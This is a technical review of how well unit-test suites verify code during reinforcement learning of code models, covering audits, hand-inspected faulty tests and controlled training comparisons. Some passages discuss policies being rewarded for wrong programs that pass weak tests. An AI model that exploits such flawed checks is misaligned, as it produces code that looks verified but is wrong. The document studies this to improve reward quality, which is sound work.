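These results measure how well tests rank programs, so they are more relevant to a pass-rate reward than to an all-or-nothing one, where a single wrong expected output can make the best program fail. The researchers also deliberately spread out the programs' scores, which made ranking easier, since a correct program is easier to tell from one that fails a quarter of the trusted tests than from one that fails one test in a hundred. However, they did not filter the tests, and agreement filtering would have removed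 some of the wrong expected outputs.

Model-written tests may contain many wrong expected outputs that need removing. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a model wrote tests to find bugs in candidate programs and predicted the expected outputs itself. Its predictions matched a reference solution on 75.6% of 1,039 tests for problems from APPS, an older collection of coding problems, and on 70.8% of 541 tests for CodeContests problems.

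### Stronger models and policies in training

The suites in these audits may do worse on code by stronger models. Fu and colleagues tested Klear-CodeTest on programs that three DeepSeek models wrote for CodeContests problems, with eight attempts per problem. They report a TPR of 91.4% and a TNR of 87.8%, averaged over the three models. The TNR fell as the models got stronger:

| Suite | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
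|---|---|---|---|
| Public CodeContests tests | 64.9% | 47.9% | 28.7% |
| Generated CodeContests tests | 89.3% | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| Klear-CodeTest | 90.7% | 88.3% | 84.3% |

One would expect this if strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving a larger share of subtle ones. But the labels behind these figures are doubtful. Fu and colleagues had no judge's verdicts, so they counted a program as correct if it passed the public tests, the generated CodeContests tests and their own tests. By that rule, each of the three suites accepts every correct program, so its TPR should be 100%. The reported TPRs are 71.9%, 89.1% and 91.4%, so the researchers must have calculated something else, and they don't explain what. The rule also favours their own suite's TNR, because any program that only their tests reject counts as a wrong program correctly rejected.

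Even with perfect labels, these audits would describe a suite only at the start of training, because the judged programs came from people or from models that had not trained on the suite's reward. Training favours wrong programs that the suite passes, so the measured TNR may overstate the share of the policy's later wrong programs that the suite rejects.

AlphaCode's audit came closest to this situation, because the researchers sampled up to a million programs per problem and examined only accepted ones. A suite that accepts one in a thousand of a model's faulty programs has a true negative rate of 99.9%. But if the model cannot solve the problem, a million attempts will still produce about a thousand accepted programs, all wrong. A policy that finds such a program during training then gets a reward for repeating it.

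To measure the effect, a developer could save accepted programs from several points in a run and check them against trusted tests. Zhang made this kind of measurement on small models, as described earlier. For contest problems, the developer could also submit a sample of the saved programs to the original site, as He and colleagues did with programs from untrained models.

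## Individual tests and programs inspected by hand

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a July 2026 report from Meta and Inria, added new tests to the original CodeContests suites and ran them on human submissions. In a sample of 257 problems, the average share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.3% to 2.1%, while the share of correct programs that passed fell from almost 100% to 90%. But on nearly half the problems the new tests rejected no additional correct programs, and on 20 they rejected more than half of the correct programs. The researchers inspected individual cases to find out why the results varied so much between problems.

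### A rule for accepting new tests

The project aimed to train models to write faster code, but it first needed reliable correctness tests. A version of CWM, a Meta model that the researchers also trained as a policy, wrote ten input generators for each problem, and each generator produced a batch of 15 inputs. The researchers then ran up to ten trusted human-written programs on each batch. If at least two programs gave identical outputs on all 15 inputs, those outputs became the expected outputs. Otherwise, the researchers dropped the batch.

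Two matching programs out of ten is a low bar, so the researchers also ran the other human submissions on the new tests and filtered in three stages:

1. They removed a test if more than 20% of the correct programs timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong answer. Caps on both kinds of removal kept most of the new tests in place.
2. They removed any "correct" program that failed the remaining tests and any "wrong" program that passed them.
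3. They dropped the problem if fewer than five correct programs were left, if more than 25% of the correct programs had failed, or if more than 5% of the wrong ones had passed.

In the third stage, new tests may reject up to a quarter of the supposedly correct programs, provided that almost none of the wrong ones still pass. Some of the "correct" programs have bugs, so a good test may reject them, but a test that rejects most of the "correct" programs is probably faulty.

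Fixed limits are also harsh on some problems. On one problem, the new tests caught 597 wrong programs that had passed the original tests, and they rejected none of the 192 correct ones. But 62 of the 1,233 wrong programs (5.03%) still passed, so the problem missed the limit by one program.

### The same symptom with different causes

The researchers examined a separate group of 50 problems more closely. These five show how differently the new tests could turn out, before any filtering:

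| Problem | Wrong programs that passed, before → after | Correct programs that passed, before → after | What inspection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 33% → 0% | 100% → 98% | bugs in three "correct" programs |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 93% | bugs in "correct" programs |
| 67 | 5% → 0% | 100% → 12% | inputs too heavy for most correct programs |
| 97 | 28% → 0% | 100% → 48% | an invalid input |
| 77 | 20% → 3% | 100% → 81% | a hard problem with many details to get right |

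The new tests gave the ideal result on problem 103. The original tests accepted 26 of the 79 wrong programs, so a policy that wrote one of those programs would have earned full reward. The new tests rejected all 26. They also rejected three of the 174 programs considered correct, but those three turned out to be buggy.

On problem 20, the original tests already rejected every program known to be wrong, so an audit would have given them a perfect true negative rate (TNR). The new tests still rejected about 7% of the programs labelled correct. Inspection showed that the new tests were valid and the rejected programs had real bugs. An audit based on the old labels would have counted each of these buggy programs as a correct program that the original tests rightly accepted.

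Bugs like these can also get into the expected outputs. A pipeline that used a random accepted program as the reference solution for problem 20 would have had about a 7% chance of picking a buggy one. Any test that triggered the bug would then reject correct programs. Zhang and colleagues name fragile reference solutions as one source of the bad tests left in RobustTests. Gaps in the validators are another, as in the earlier tree problem, where the validator accepted distances that no valid edge lengths could produce.

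On problem 67, only 2 of the 17 correct programs passed the new tests, and most of the failures were timeouts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a policy could solve this problem correctly and usually get 0. The researchers attribute the failures to test inputs that are too large for a correctness check. But if the inputs were within the problem's limits, the programs may have been too slow, and the contest's own tests may have missed this. The language also matters, because the researchers kept only Python submissions, and Python is much slower than the C++ that most contestants use.

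Timeouts are also less repeatable than wrong answers. On two of the 257 problems, the share of correct programs that passed went up after the researchers added tests. Extra tests can't make a program more likely to pass, so some programs must have timed out in one run and finished in the other.

The size of a problem's loss doesn't show its cause. Problem 97 lost 13 of its 25 correct programs because of an input that broke the problem's rules. Problem 77 lost 30 of 154, and inspection suggested that it was a hard problem with many subtleties that the original tests had missed. Problem 77 stayed in the dataset because its loss was below 25% and fewer than 5% of the wrong programs still passed.

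The researchers suggest checking which programs fail the same tests. If several tests reject the same group of similar programs, those programs probably share a bug. If a single test rejects many correct programs, the test is more likely to be invalid or too slow. The filter doesn't make this comparison, so it drops a problem when the evidence is unclear. It can therefore discard problems on which many contestants made the same undetected mistake, even though those problems most need stricter tests. The researchers acknowledge that heavy filtering can leave mostly easy problems.

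On problem 24, the original tests accepted 25 of 41 wrong programs, and none of the ten generators produced a usable batch of tests, so there was nothing to filter.

### threeSum: a bug that needs the right repeats

In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues print a faulty program and the tests that failed to catch it. The problem, threeSum, gives a list of numbers and a target, and asks for every set of three numbers that adds up to the target, without repeats.

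The program sorts the list, fixes one number, and places a left pointer on the next number and a right pointer on the last one. If the sum of the three numbers is too small, it moves the left pointer right, and if the sum is too large, it moves the right pointer left. When the sum is correct, it saves the triplet and moves both pointers one step inward. It doesn't skip numbers equal to the ones it has just used, as a correct program would.

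With the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a target of 0, the program first fixes −2:

| Left pointer | Right pointer | Sum | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd number (1) | 5th number (1) | −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 | saves [−2, 1, 1] |
| 3rd number (1) | 4th number (1) | −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 | saves [−2, 1, 1] again |
| 4th number | 3rd number | | stops, because the pointers have crossed |

No other starting number gives a sum of 0, so the program returns the triplet twice instead of once. If the list had only three 1s, the pointers would meet after the first triplet and the answer would be correct.

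The fixed suite had eight tests, and some of their lists contained repeated numbers. The longest list had two 0s. After the program saves [−4, 0, 4] from that list, the left pointer moves to the second 0 and the right pointer moves from 4 to 3, so the program doesn't find that triplet again. The bug appears only when the numbers under both pointers repeat.

Before training, the test-writing model came close to finding the bug with the list [0, 0, 0, 0]. The faulty program handles four zeros correctly but would fail on five. After training, six of the model's eight tests for this problem catch the bug, including the one with four 1s.

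Wang and colleagues describe the fixed tests as human-annotated, but they took their training questions from KodCode, where GPT-4o wrote the tests. KodCode requires full branch coverage, and these eight tests don't achieve it on the reference solution printed in the paper. None of them makes that solution skip a repeated number on the right. A test with the list [−2, 0, 2, 2] would run that line, but the faulty program gives the right answer for this list too, so tests with full coverage could still have missed the bug.

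The case shows a gap in one test suite, which a frozen model could also have filled by writing the same list in advance. The test writer in Code-A1 had a better chance of finding the right input because it could read the faulty program and was rewarded for making it fail.

### Correct answers, missing inputs

Zhu and colleagues examine the flower-arranging problem from rStar-Coder in an appendix. The task is to count the ways to fill a row of 2n − 2 spaces with four types of flower so that the row contains exactly n consecutive flowers of one type. The tests have a different fault here, which is that they stop at n = 9 although n can reach 30, so they fail to catch the slow program described earlier.

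A short formula shows that the expected outputs themselves are right. If the run of n flowers is at one end of the row, there are 4 choices for its type, 3 for the flower next to it and 4 for each of the others. If the run is in the middle, it has two neighbours with 3 choices each. Adding up all the positions gives

24 × 4ⁿ⁻³ + 36 × (n − 3) × 4ⁿ⁻⁴

For n = 9 the formula gives 319,488, which matches the suite, and the other six expected outputs match too. Agreement among the model's programs therefore produced the correct answer for every input in the suite. The formula also gives the answer for n = 30 instantly, so adding a test of that size would have caught the slow program.

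A timeout at n = 30 would be the program's fault, since a fast method exists. On problem 67, the researchers blamed the tests for the timeouts. Their 20% rule uses the other correct programs to decide whether the program or the test is at fault. This works as long as most of those programs are fast enough, but if more than a fifth are too slow, the rule marks for removal the tests that would reveal the problem.

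### From a faulty suite to a faulty policy

One counterexample proves that a test suite has a gap, and anyone with the program and the input can check it. But a counterexample can't show how common such gaps are, because researchers choose which cases to publish. The Meta and Inria team picked examples that covered different kinds of outcome, and Wang and colleagues used threeSum to illustrate what their test writer had learned.

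These cases also don't show that training taught a policy the mistake. People wrote the wrong programs for problem 103, and Zhu and colleagues constructed the slow flower program themselves. The policy in Code-A1 wrote the faulty threeSum program, but Wang and colleagues describe the program as an initial solution, so the policy probably made this mistake before the reward could reinforce it.

More direct evidence would be a training run in which the reward on a fixed suite kept rising while results on stricter held-out tests did not. There appears to be no such documented run with unit tests from 2025 or 2026. The closest match is the earlier arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, but they deliberately put the faults in the checker. In Zhang's runs with real unit tests, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow.

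Zhu and colleagues tested whether the reward and the share of problems solved would diverge by extending one run from 250 to 650 steps and evaluating the policy every 50 steps. Both rose throughout. However, the reward came from a frozen reward model, so the result is weak evidence about gaps in a fixed test suite.

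## Training runs on the same problems with different test suites

An audit counts a test suite's mistakes but doesn't show whether training on the suite makes a policy better at programming. The direct way to find out is to train the same starting model twice on the same problems, with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the tests, and then score both policies on the same independent benchmark. Any difference between their scores must come from the tests or from chance, since scores vary slightly even between runs with identical settings.

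Most of these experiments evaluate models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are the share of problems solved at the first attempt. Scores are comparable only within a paper, because each team used its own selection of problems and settings. For example, the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 38.5%, 42.5% and 54.1% in three of the papers.

### New tests for old problems

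For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on worked reasoning, then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces any group in which all the programs earned the same reward. A program earned +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. Training with the CodeContests+ tests instead of the original CodeContests tests raised the score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

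These gains are small considering that over 4,000 of the old suites had rejected nearly all the correct submissions in the audit. It is also unclear which problems the two runs used. Wang and colleagues write in one place that both runs used the same problems, and in another that they trained on the original dataset and on a selection of CodeContests+ problems whose new suites had a TPR and TNR of at least 90%. If the problems differed, part of the gain may come from the selection. If both runs used the selected problems, the comparison favored the new suites, because the problems were chosen for how well those suites worked on them.

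Three other teams compared their own tests with older ones, all starting from Qwen3-4B:

| Builder's suite | Older suite | Before training | After training on older suite | After training on builder's suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | TACO | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Klear-CodeTest | TACO | 54.1% | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | CodeContests+ | 42.5% | 43.9% | 46.7% |

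He et al. trained models with GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward on about 5,000 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO, using the tests from one dataset or the other. They took the version with the highest validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. On the first attempt, the two trained models differed by 2.5 percentage points, which is fewer than three problems. The gap was wider with ten attempts per problem, where the model trained on HardTests solved 68 problems, the one trained on TACO solved 60, and the untrained model solved 59.

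In their Klear-CodeTest experiment, Fu and colleagues gave both runs 16 tests per problem. They measured how often Qwen3-4B passed each test suite, dropped the problems it never passed, and kept 3,000 problems for each run. Because they did this separately for the two suites, the runs may not have used the same problems, so the comparison is only partly controlled. The run with the older tests gained 3.2 points, compared with 5 for the run with the new tests.

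For CodeHacker, Shi and colleagues trained models on Codeforces problems and tested them on 287 AtCoder problems. They report percentages by difficulty, which convert to whole numbers of problems. The untrained model solved 122, the model trained on CodeContests+ solved 126, and the one trained with the added tests solved 134. On medium problems, the untrained model solved 43, the model trained on CodeContests+ solved 40, and the one trained with the added tests solved 45.

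Each model probably had one counted attempt per problem, since the scores are whole numbers of problems solved, so chance could affect the scores a lot. If each model solves 60 of the 287 problems about half the time, two equally good models would typically differ by about five problems. The observed difference of eight is larger, but not by enough to be convincing on its own.

### Training on programs that passed

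He et al. also tried rejection sampling, a simpler way of using test results. The model writes several attempts per problem, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate a selection of them. They sampled five attempts per problem from Qwen3-4B and kept the 4,989 problems on which at least one attempt passed HardTests and at least one failed. From these they built three training sets, each with one attempt per problem.

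| Attempts used for fine-tuning | Solved at first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Only ones that failed | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Only ones that passed | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on any of the three sets lowered the model's first-attempt score. The passing programs lowered it least and gave the best result over ten attempts, so the verdicts carried useful information. But this experiment used only one suite, so it can't show that HardTests gives better verdicts than another suite would. Training on the random programs lowered the first-attempt score more than training on the failing ones, although some of the random programs were correct. This is most likely due to chance, so differences of about a point in this table mean little.

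### RobustTests against four other suites

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, to evaluate RobustTests. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+, using five suites with roughly 40 tests per problem. For the naive version, they had a model write tests directly and used a reference solution to check and correct them.

| Suite | Reward | LiveCodeBench |
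|---|---|---|
| Naive generation | all-or-nothing | 65.75% |
| HardTests | all-or-nothing | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | all-or-nothing | 65.41% |
| CodeContests-O | all-or-nothing | 66.21% |
| RobustTests | graded | 68.39% |

The first four models scored within a point of each other, and the simplest method beat two of the more elaborate ones. The results look similar on Codeforces problems, where the first four models performed better than about 91% to 92% of human contestants and the RobustTests model performed better than 94.7%.

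Zhang and colleagues don't list a score for Qwen3-32B before training, so the four similar scores could mean that training helped about equally with every suite, or that it helped little with any of them.

The comparison also changes the reward along with the test suite, because only the RobustTests run used the graded reward. The printed formula for this reward mistakenly gives 1.1 when the number of tests passed equals 1. Under that formula, a program that passed one test out of 40 would earn 1.1, while one that passed all 40 would earn only 0.1. The text describes a reward that leads the policy gradually toward full correctness, so the formula must mean a pass rate of 1.

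The corrected rewards given earlier fit a formula with a single scale, s = 0.1. A program gets 1 + s for passing every test, −s for passing none, and s times its pass rate otherwise. At s = 0, the formula becomes the ordinary all-or-nothing reward. Zhang and colleagues varied s from 0 to 0.20. Performance dropped clearly at 0 and was stable from 0.05 to 0.20.

For example, suppose that in a group of eight programs, the group size used in training, one program is correct but fails one bad test out of 40, and the other seven pass half the tests. Under an all-or-nothing reward, all eight get 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. Under the graded reward, the correct program gets 0.0975 and the others get 0.05. GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, so the correct program's advantage is about +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to pass under the all-or-nothing reward.

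The graded reward gives much less protection when a faulty program passes the bad test. If one of the seven returns the wrong answer the test expects and passes the whole suite, it gets a reward of 1.1 and an advantage of about +2.6. The correct program's advantage falls to about −0.3, so the update makes the correct program less likely.

### How much of the gain comes from the tests

Zhang and colleagues also trained with parts of their method removed, which separates the effect of the tests from that of the reward.

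| Tests | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% | 66.30% |
| CodeContests+, chosen for variety | 66.91% | – |
| With new tests, not chosen for variety | 66.82% | – |
| RobustTests without the input validator | 66.02% | 67.21% |
| RobustTests | 67.84% | 68.39% |

The full method beats CodeContests+ by 2.98 points. Without the graded reward, it leads by 2.43 points, about four fifths as much. When both suites use the graded reward, the lead is 2.09 points.

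Selecting a more varied set of the existing tests raised the score by 1.5 points, slightly more than adding new tests without selecting for variety. If that result replicates, a developer could get about half of the benefit without writing any tests. Removing the validator lowered the score by 1.8 points under the all-or-nothing reward, which is most of the lead over CodeContests+. The graded reward helped most without the validator, as expected if it reduces the effect of invalid tests.

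A manual check found that about 10% of the tests it covered were invalid, even with the validator. If invalid tests were spread evenly, only about 1.5% of 40-test suites would have none, so correct programs would rarely earn the all-or-nothing reward. The model could hardly have reached 67.84% if correct programs were so rarely rewarded. The invalid tests are therefore probably concentrated in a minority of problems, or many of them do not make correct programs fail.

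### CodeContests-O and the match with audit accuracy

Cai and colleagues audited several suites and also trained models on them, so their results can show whether the more accurate suites produced better models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to Codeforces problems, then trained it with GRPO on each dataset. The starting score was 25.1%. The table also includes J (TPR + TNR − 1) from their audit.

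| Suite | J | LiveCodeBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests | 0.57 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests | 0.67 | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, each command run once | 0.72 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+, five times | 0.73 | 29.6% |
| CodeContests+, three times | 0.74 | 29.2% |
| CodeContests-O | 0.80 | 34.6% |

More accurate suites tended to produce better models, but larger differences in accuracy didn't always produce larger differences in model scores. HardTests and the smallest version of CodeContests+ differ by 0.15 in J, but the models trained with them scored almost the same, at 26.54% and 26.52%. The smallest and largest versions of CodeContests+ differ by about 0.01 in J, and their models scored 3 points apart.

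The HardTests row is also not a controlled comparison, because HardTests uses a different set of coding problems, more than twice as large. The other datasets share nearly all their problems, though the original CodeContests has about 1,900 more than the rest.

CodeContests-O has the largest lead in any of these experiments, but some of it may be recovery from the earlier fine-tuning. That fine-tuning had left the model worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's general-purpose version, which scored 29.3%. Even after training on CodeContests-O, the model solved slightly fewer hard problems than the Instruct version (2.5% versus 2.7%).

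### When other teams test a suite

In all six experiments by the developers of a suite, their own suite produced the best model. None of these teams gives error bars for its training scores or reports a spread across repeated runs. The advantages look different when another team does the training:

| Comparison | In the builders' experiment | In another team's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests against an older or simpler suite | +2.5 points over TACO | −0.6 against CodeContests (Cai and colleagues); −0.5 against naive generation (Zhang and colleagues) |
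| CodeContests+ against CodeContests | +0.7 to +2.6, depending on difficulty | −0.6 to +2.5, depending on the version (Cai and colleagues) |
| CodeContests-O against CodeContests+ | +5.0 to +8.1, depending on the version | +0.8 (Zhang and colleagues) |

The original results may still be right, since Zhang and colleagues used a much stronger model, fewer problems, and their own version of HardTests with a limit on the number of tests. But a developer choosing a suite can't count on getting the advantage its builders reported. No other team in these experiments has yet tested RobustTests, CodeHacker's tests or Klear-CodeTest in this way.

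### A comparison with repeated runs

Zhang's study of leaky rewards, mentioned earlier, is the most careful comparison. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, using two test suites built by others. The original suite has about three tests per problem, and the extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran 400 training steps with each of five random seeds on each suite, and published the analysis plan before the data existed.

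On problems held out from training, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The gap was this small even though Zhang scored both sets of models with the MBPP+ tests, which should if anything favour the models trained on that kind of test. Two models from other families also stayed within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

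The original tests rewarded some wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests. About 48% had real bugs, and the rest had failed because of faults in the tests or similar artefacts. The untrained models already produced these bugs, and rewarding the bugs did not make the models measurably worse on new problems.

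Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. So an audit that takes little compute can locate the faulty rewards, although removing them gained almost nothing here.

The result may not hold for larger models, longer runs or harder problems. The first model also gained less than three points in total from training, so a real difference of 0.75 points, the largest that is plausible given the data, would be about a quarter of that gain.

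### Why unequal suites can train similar models

Chance explains much of the confusion. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model four times with the same error-free tests, and the final scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that much variation, two runs using identical tests would typically differ by almost 2 points. The four similar suites in the RobustTests comparison differ by less than 1 point, so chance alone could explain their order. RobustTests leads CodeContests+ by more, but one run of each isn't enough to establish that lead.

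Repeating each run a few times doesn't always show whether a change helps or hurts. Plesner and colleagues used three to six runs per setting to measure the effect of flipping 20% of the verdicts, and the 95% confidence interval still ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Their validation set had only 90 problems, so a larger one may give less noisy results.

The expected effect is also small. In the earlier experiment by Rad and colleagues, who averaged five runs per setting, lowering J from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced performance by 2.2 points. If real suites behaved similarly, the 0.15 gap in J between HardTests and the smallest CodeContests+ suite would reduce it by about one point, which the noise in a single run could easily hide. This is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't random.

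Filtering by difficulty probably also narrows the differences. Zhang and colleagues used the CodeContests+ tests to choose their problems, keeping those that Qwen3-32B passed between 20% and 90% of the time. This removes problems whose CodeContests+ suites reject every program or accept nearly every program, so the CodeContests+ run did not train on its worst suites. Fu and colleagues dropped problems with no passing programs for both of their suites. Cai and colleagues describe no such filter, and their scores span 8 points. That fits the explanation, but their starting model was also much weaker, and nobody has trained on the same suites with and without the filter.

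GRPO has a similar effect during training. If a suite rejects every correct program, the audit counts all of those rejections, but the policy's attempts usually all get the same reward, so the problem provides no training signal. If most of HardTests' rejections of correct programs in Cai and colleagues' audit came from such suites, about two thirds of its 26,600 problems would still work, which is more than CodeContests+ has in total. This could explain how HardTests trained an equally good model despite its much lower TPR. The average TPR isn't enough to tell whether this happened, because it would be the same if every suite rejected a third of the correct programs.

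The data mostly contradict a third possibility, that the policy's wrong programs are so crude that even a weak suite catches them. Zhang's small models wrote many wrong programs that passed the original tests. When Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their method, more of Qwen3-32B's programs passed the resulting weaker suites on the same problems. In both cases, the tests changed which programs earned the reward. Zhang's experiment instead suggests that a policy can receive a fair number of wrong rewards and still learn about as much from the correct ones.

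Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the variety of a test suite to estimate, with little compute, how useful it will be for training. Their measure is the entropy of the tests' failure patterns divided by the number of faulty programs, where a test's failure pattern is the set of faulty programs it catches. The entropy is highest when the tests are spread evenly over many patterns. Four tests that catch the same faulty programs have an entropy of 0 bits, while four that each catch a different set have 2 bits. In their runs, suites that scored higher on the measure also produced better models. But RobustTests selects its tests by grouping these same patterns, which partly explains its high score, and the scores of the other four suites are too close together to test whether the measure predicts usefulness for training.

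## Training runs on fully synthetic datasets

In the comparisons so far, nearly all the expected outputs came from human-written solutions. For AceCode-87K, KodCode and the new problems in rStar-Coder, models generated the questions, tests and expected outputs. Researchers have trained policies on all three datasets and scored them on benchmarks with separate tests, so a policy that only learned to satisfy faulty training tests should not score higher.

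### AceCoder's runs

Zeng and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with an all-or-nothing reward and Reinforce++, an algorithm that needs no critic. They used only the hardest quarter of AceCode-87K, the questions on which sampled programs had a low average pass rate and widely varying results. Wrong expected outputs also lower pass rates, so this selection may have raised the share of faulty test suites. Each run went through the questions once, in about 80 steps, and took six hours on eight H100 GPUs.

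| Starting model | Average of nine scores | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 → 52.3 | 61.6 → 84.1 | 28.7 → 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 → 50.9 | 81.7 → 84.1 | 29.0 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 → 55.9 | 91.5 → 90.9 | 34.2 → 34.9 |

Two thirds of the large gain in the first row comes from the HumanEval problems, which count twice in the average, once with their original tests and once with a stricter set. The other seven scores rose by an average of 3.3 points.

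A base model has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering requests. The instruct version of the same model, which has had that training, scored 91.5% on HumanEval before Zeng and colleagues trained it. The base model still scored lower than that after its 80 training steps. Much of its gain probably came from learning to give a complete answer in the expected form. Even a weak test suite can teach that, because a program that doesn't run fails every test.

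The instruct versions are a better test of whether models learn programming from the suites, and they improved much less. The coding model's largest gain was on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use software libraries, where one of its two scores rose from 19.6% to 23.0% and the other fell from 20.3% to 19.6%. It solved one fewer HumanEval problem than before. With mostly one attempt per problem and one run per model, an average gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

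### KodCode's runs

Xu and colleagues trained two instruct models with GRPO on 9,500 randomly chosen KodCode questions, also with an all-or-nothing reward. They sampled 16 programs per question and trained for 256 steps.

| Score | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all benchmarks | 52.3 → 54.0 | 47.6 → 50.3 |
| HumanEval | 91.5 → 90.2 | 86.0 → 91.5 |
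| MBPP | 83.1 → 86.5 | 78.8 → 82.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 57.4 → 64.5 | 57.7 → 57.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 23.0 → 19.9 | 12.4 → 18.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 4.4 → 3.3 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

The coding model got better at easy contest problems but worse at medium ones. Its score on medium problems fell throughout the run, from 23.0% to 21.1% at step 128 and 19.9% at the end, even as its overall average kept rising.

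Xu and colleagues think KodCode has too few very difficult contest problems, which is consistent with their filter discarding about half of the questions modelled on Codeforces. Weak tests could have the same effect, since a suite with only small inputs rewards a slow solution as much as the faster one that a harder problem requires. These runs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The general-purpose model improved by more than six points on the same medium problems, so training on KodCode doesn't always make a policy worse at them. It started much lower than the other model, and the two ended about a point apart. Training on KodCode may help a model that is still weak at this level but add little for one that has already learned the skills it needs.

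### Synthetic data compared with contest problems

Neither team trained the same policy on human-written problems for comparison, but Zhu and colleagues did. They used DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 problems taken largely from programming contests, each with at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them. They trained two Qwen3 base models in separate runs on DeepCoder, rStar-Coder's synthetic problems and KodCode. Every run lasted 250 steps and used GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. The scores are percentages averaged over eight attempts per problem.

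| Model and training data | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 13.75 | 19.03 | 61.70 | 5.35 | 24.96 |
| 8B, DeepCoder | 23.60 | 32.00 | 76.01 | 16.43 | 37.01 |
| 8B, rStar-Coder | 23.30 | 29.44 | 75.79 | 13.19 | 35.43 |
| 8B, KodCode | 21.40 | 27.87 | 73.24 | 11.64 | 33.54 |
| 14B, untrained | 21.37 | 26.25 | 71.09 | 8.45 | 31.79 |
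| 14B, DeepCoder | 25.94 | 34.30 | 75.45 | 20.79 | 39.12 |
| 14B, rStar-Coder | 27.24 | 33.26 | 77.54 | 15.65 | 38.42 |
| 14B, KodCode | 26.12 | 32.32 | 78.39 | 14.10 | 37.73 |

DeepCoder gave the highest average for both models, but the synthetic datasets gave most of the same improvement. For the 8-billion-parameter model, rStar-Coder gave 87% of DeepCoder's improvement and KodCode gave 71%. For the larger model, they gave 90% and 81%.

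With the larger model, DeepCoder leads only because of Codeforces. Without that benchmark, both synthetic datasets have a slightly higher average. The large Codeforces gap, five to seven points, could mean that models learn something from contest problems with thorough tests that they don't learn from the synthetic ones. It could also come from overlap between DeepCoder and the Codeforces test problems. DeepCoder's developers made sure that it shares no problems with the LiveCodeBench test set, but Zhu and colleagues describe no such check for their Codeforces sample.

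The gaps in the averages can't be attributed to test quality alone, because the questions and their difficulty also differ. If KodCode's questions are easier, for example, all eight programs will pass in more groups, and those groups will be wasted even if the tests are perfect. Each combination was also run only once, and the earlier runs by Plesner and colleagues with identical tests typically differed by almost two points, which is more than either gap for the larger model.

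Zhu and colleagues point out that KodCode fell behind even though it supplied nearly twice as much data. This is less surprising given that the run may have been too short to use all of that data. If each batch contained 128 problems, 250 steps used 32,000, enough to go through DeepCoder once and start again, but not enough to finish a dataset twice its size.

None of these teams tried to isolate the effect of the tests by keeping DeepCoder's problems and replacing only their test suites with ones for which a model also supplied the expected outputs.

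### How far synthetic checking limits the data

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) uses the term "verification ceiling" for the limit that model-written tests place on training data. If a program has to pass such tests to enter the dataset, the data can't be better than the tests. The dataset loses correct programs that the tests reject, as well as problems too hard for the models that write the tests and solutions.

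The researchers drew all their evidence from supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3 wrote problems, tests and solutions, and the researchers used the tests to select 70,000 solutions on which to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They added the same amount of public contest data to every training set and averaged the results of three runs per setting.

Models trained with better tests solved more problems. The solve rate was three percentage points higher when the test writer was given a candidate solution and told to target its edge cases than when it was given only the problem statement. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidate solutions would fail added another percentage point.

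Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by three points, but requiring a third or fourth lowered it. The stricter filters had removed a larger share of the hard problems, and training benefited from hard problems. In a separate experiment, training on a set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems gave a score six points higher than training on a set with those proportions reversed.

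Gureja and colleagues also had programmers review the tests for 300 Python solutions. The tests were correct and complete for only 21% of the solutions, and correct but incomplete for another 53.6%. Of the solutions that had failed the model-written tests, 49% passed new tests written by junior experts. The model-written tests were of the simplest kind, so these figures may overstate the problems in suites that have gone through agreement filtering.

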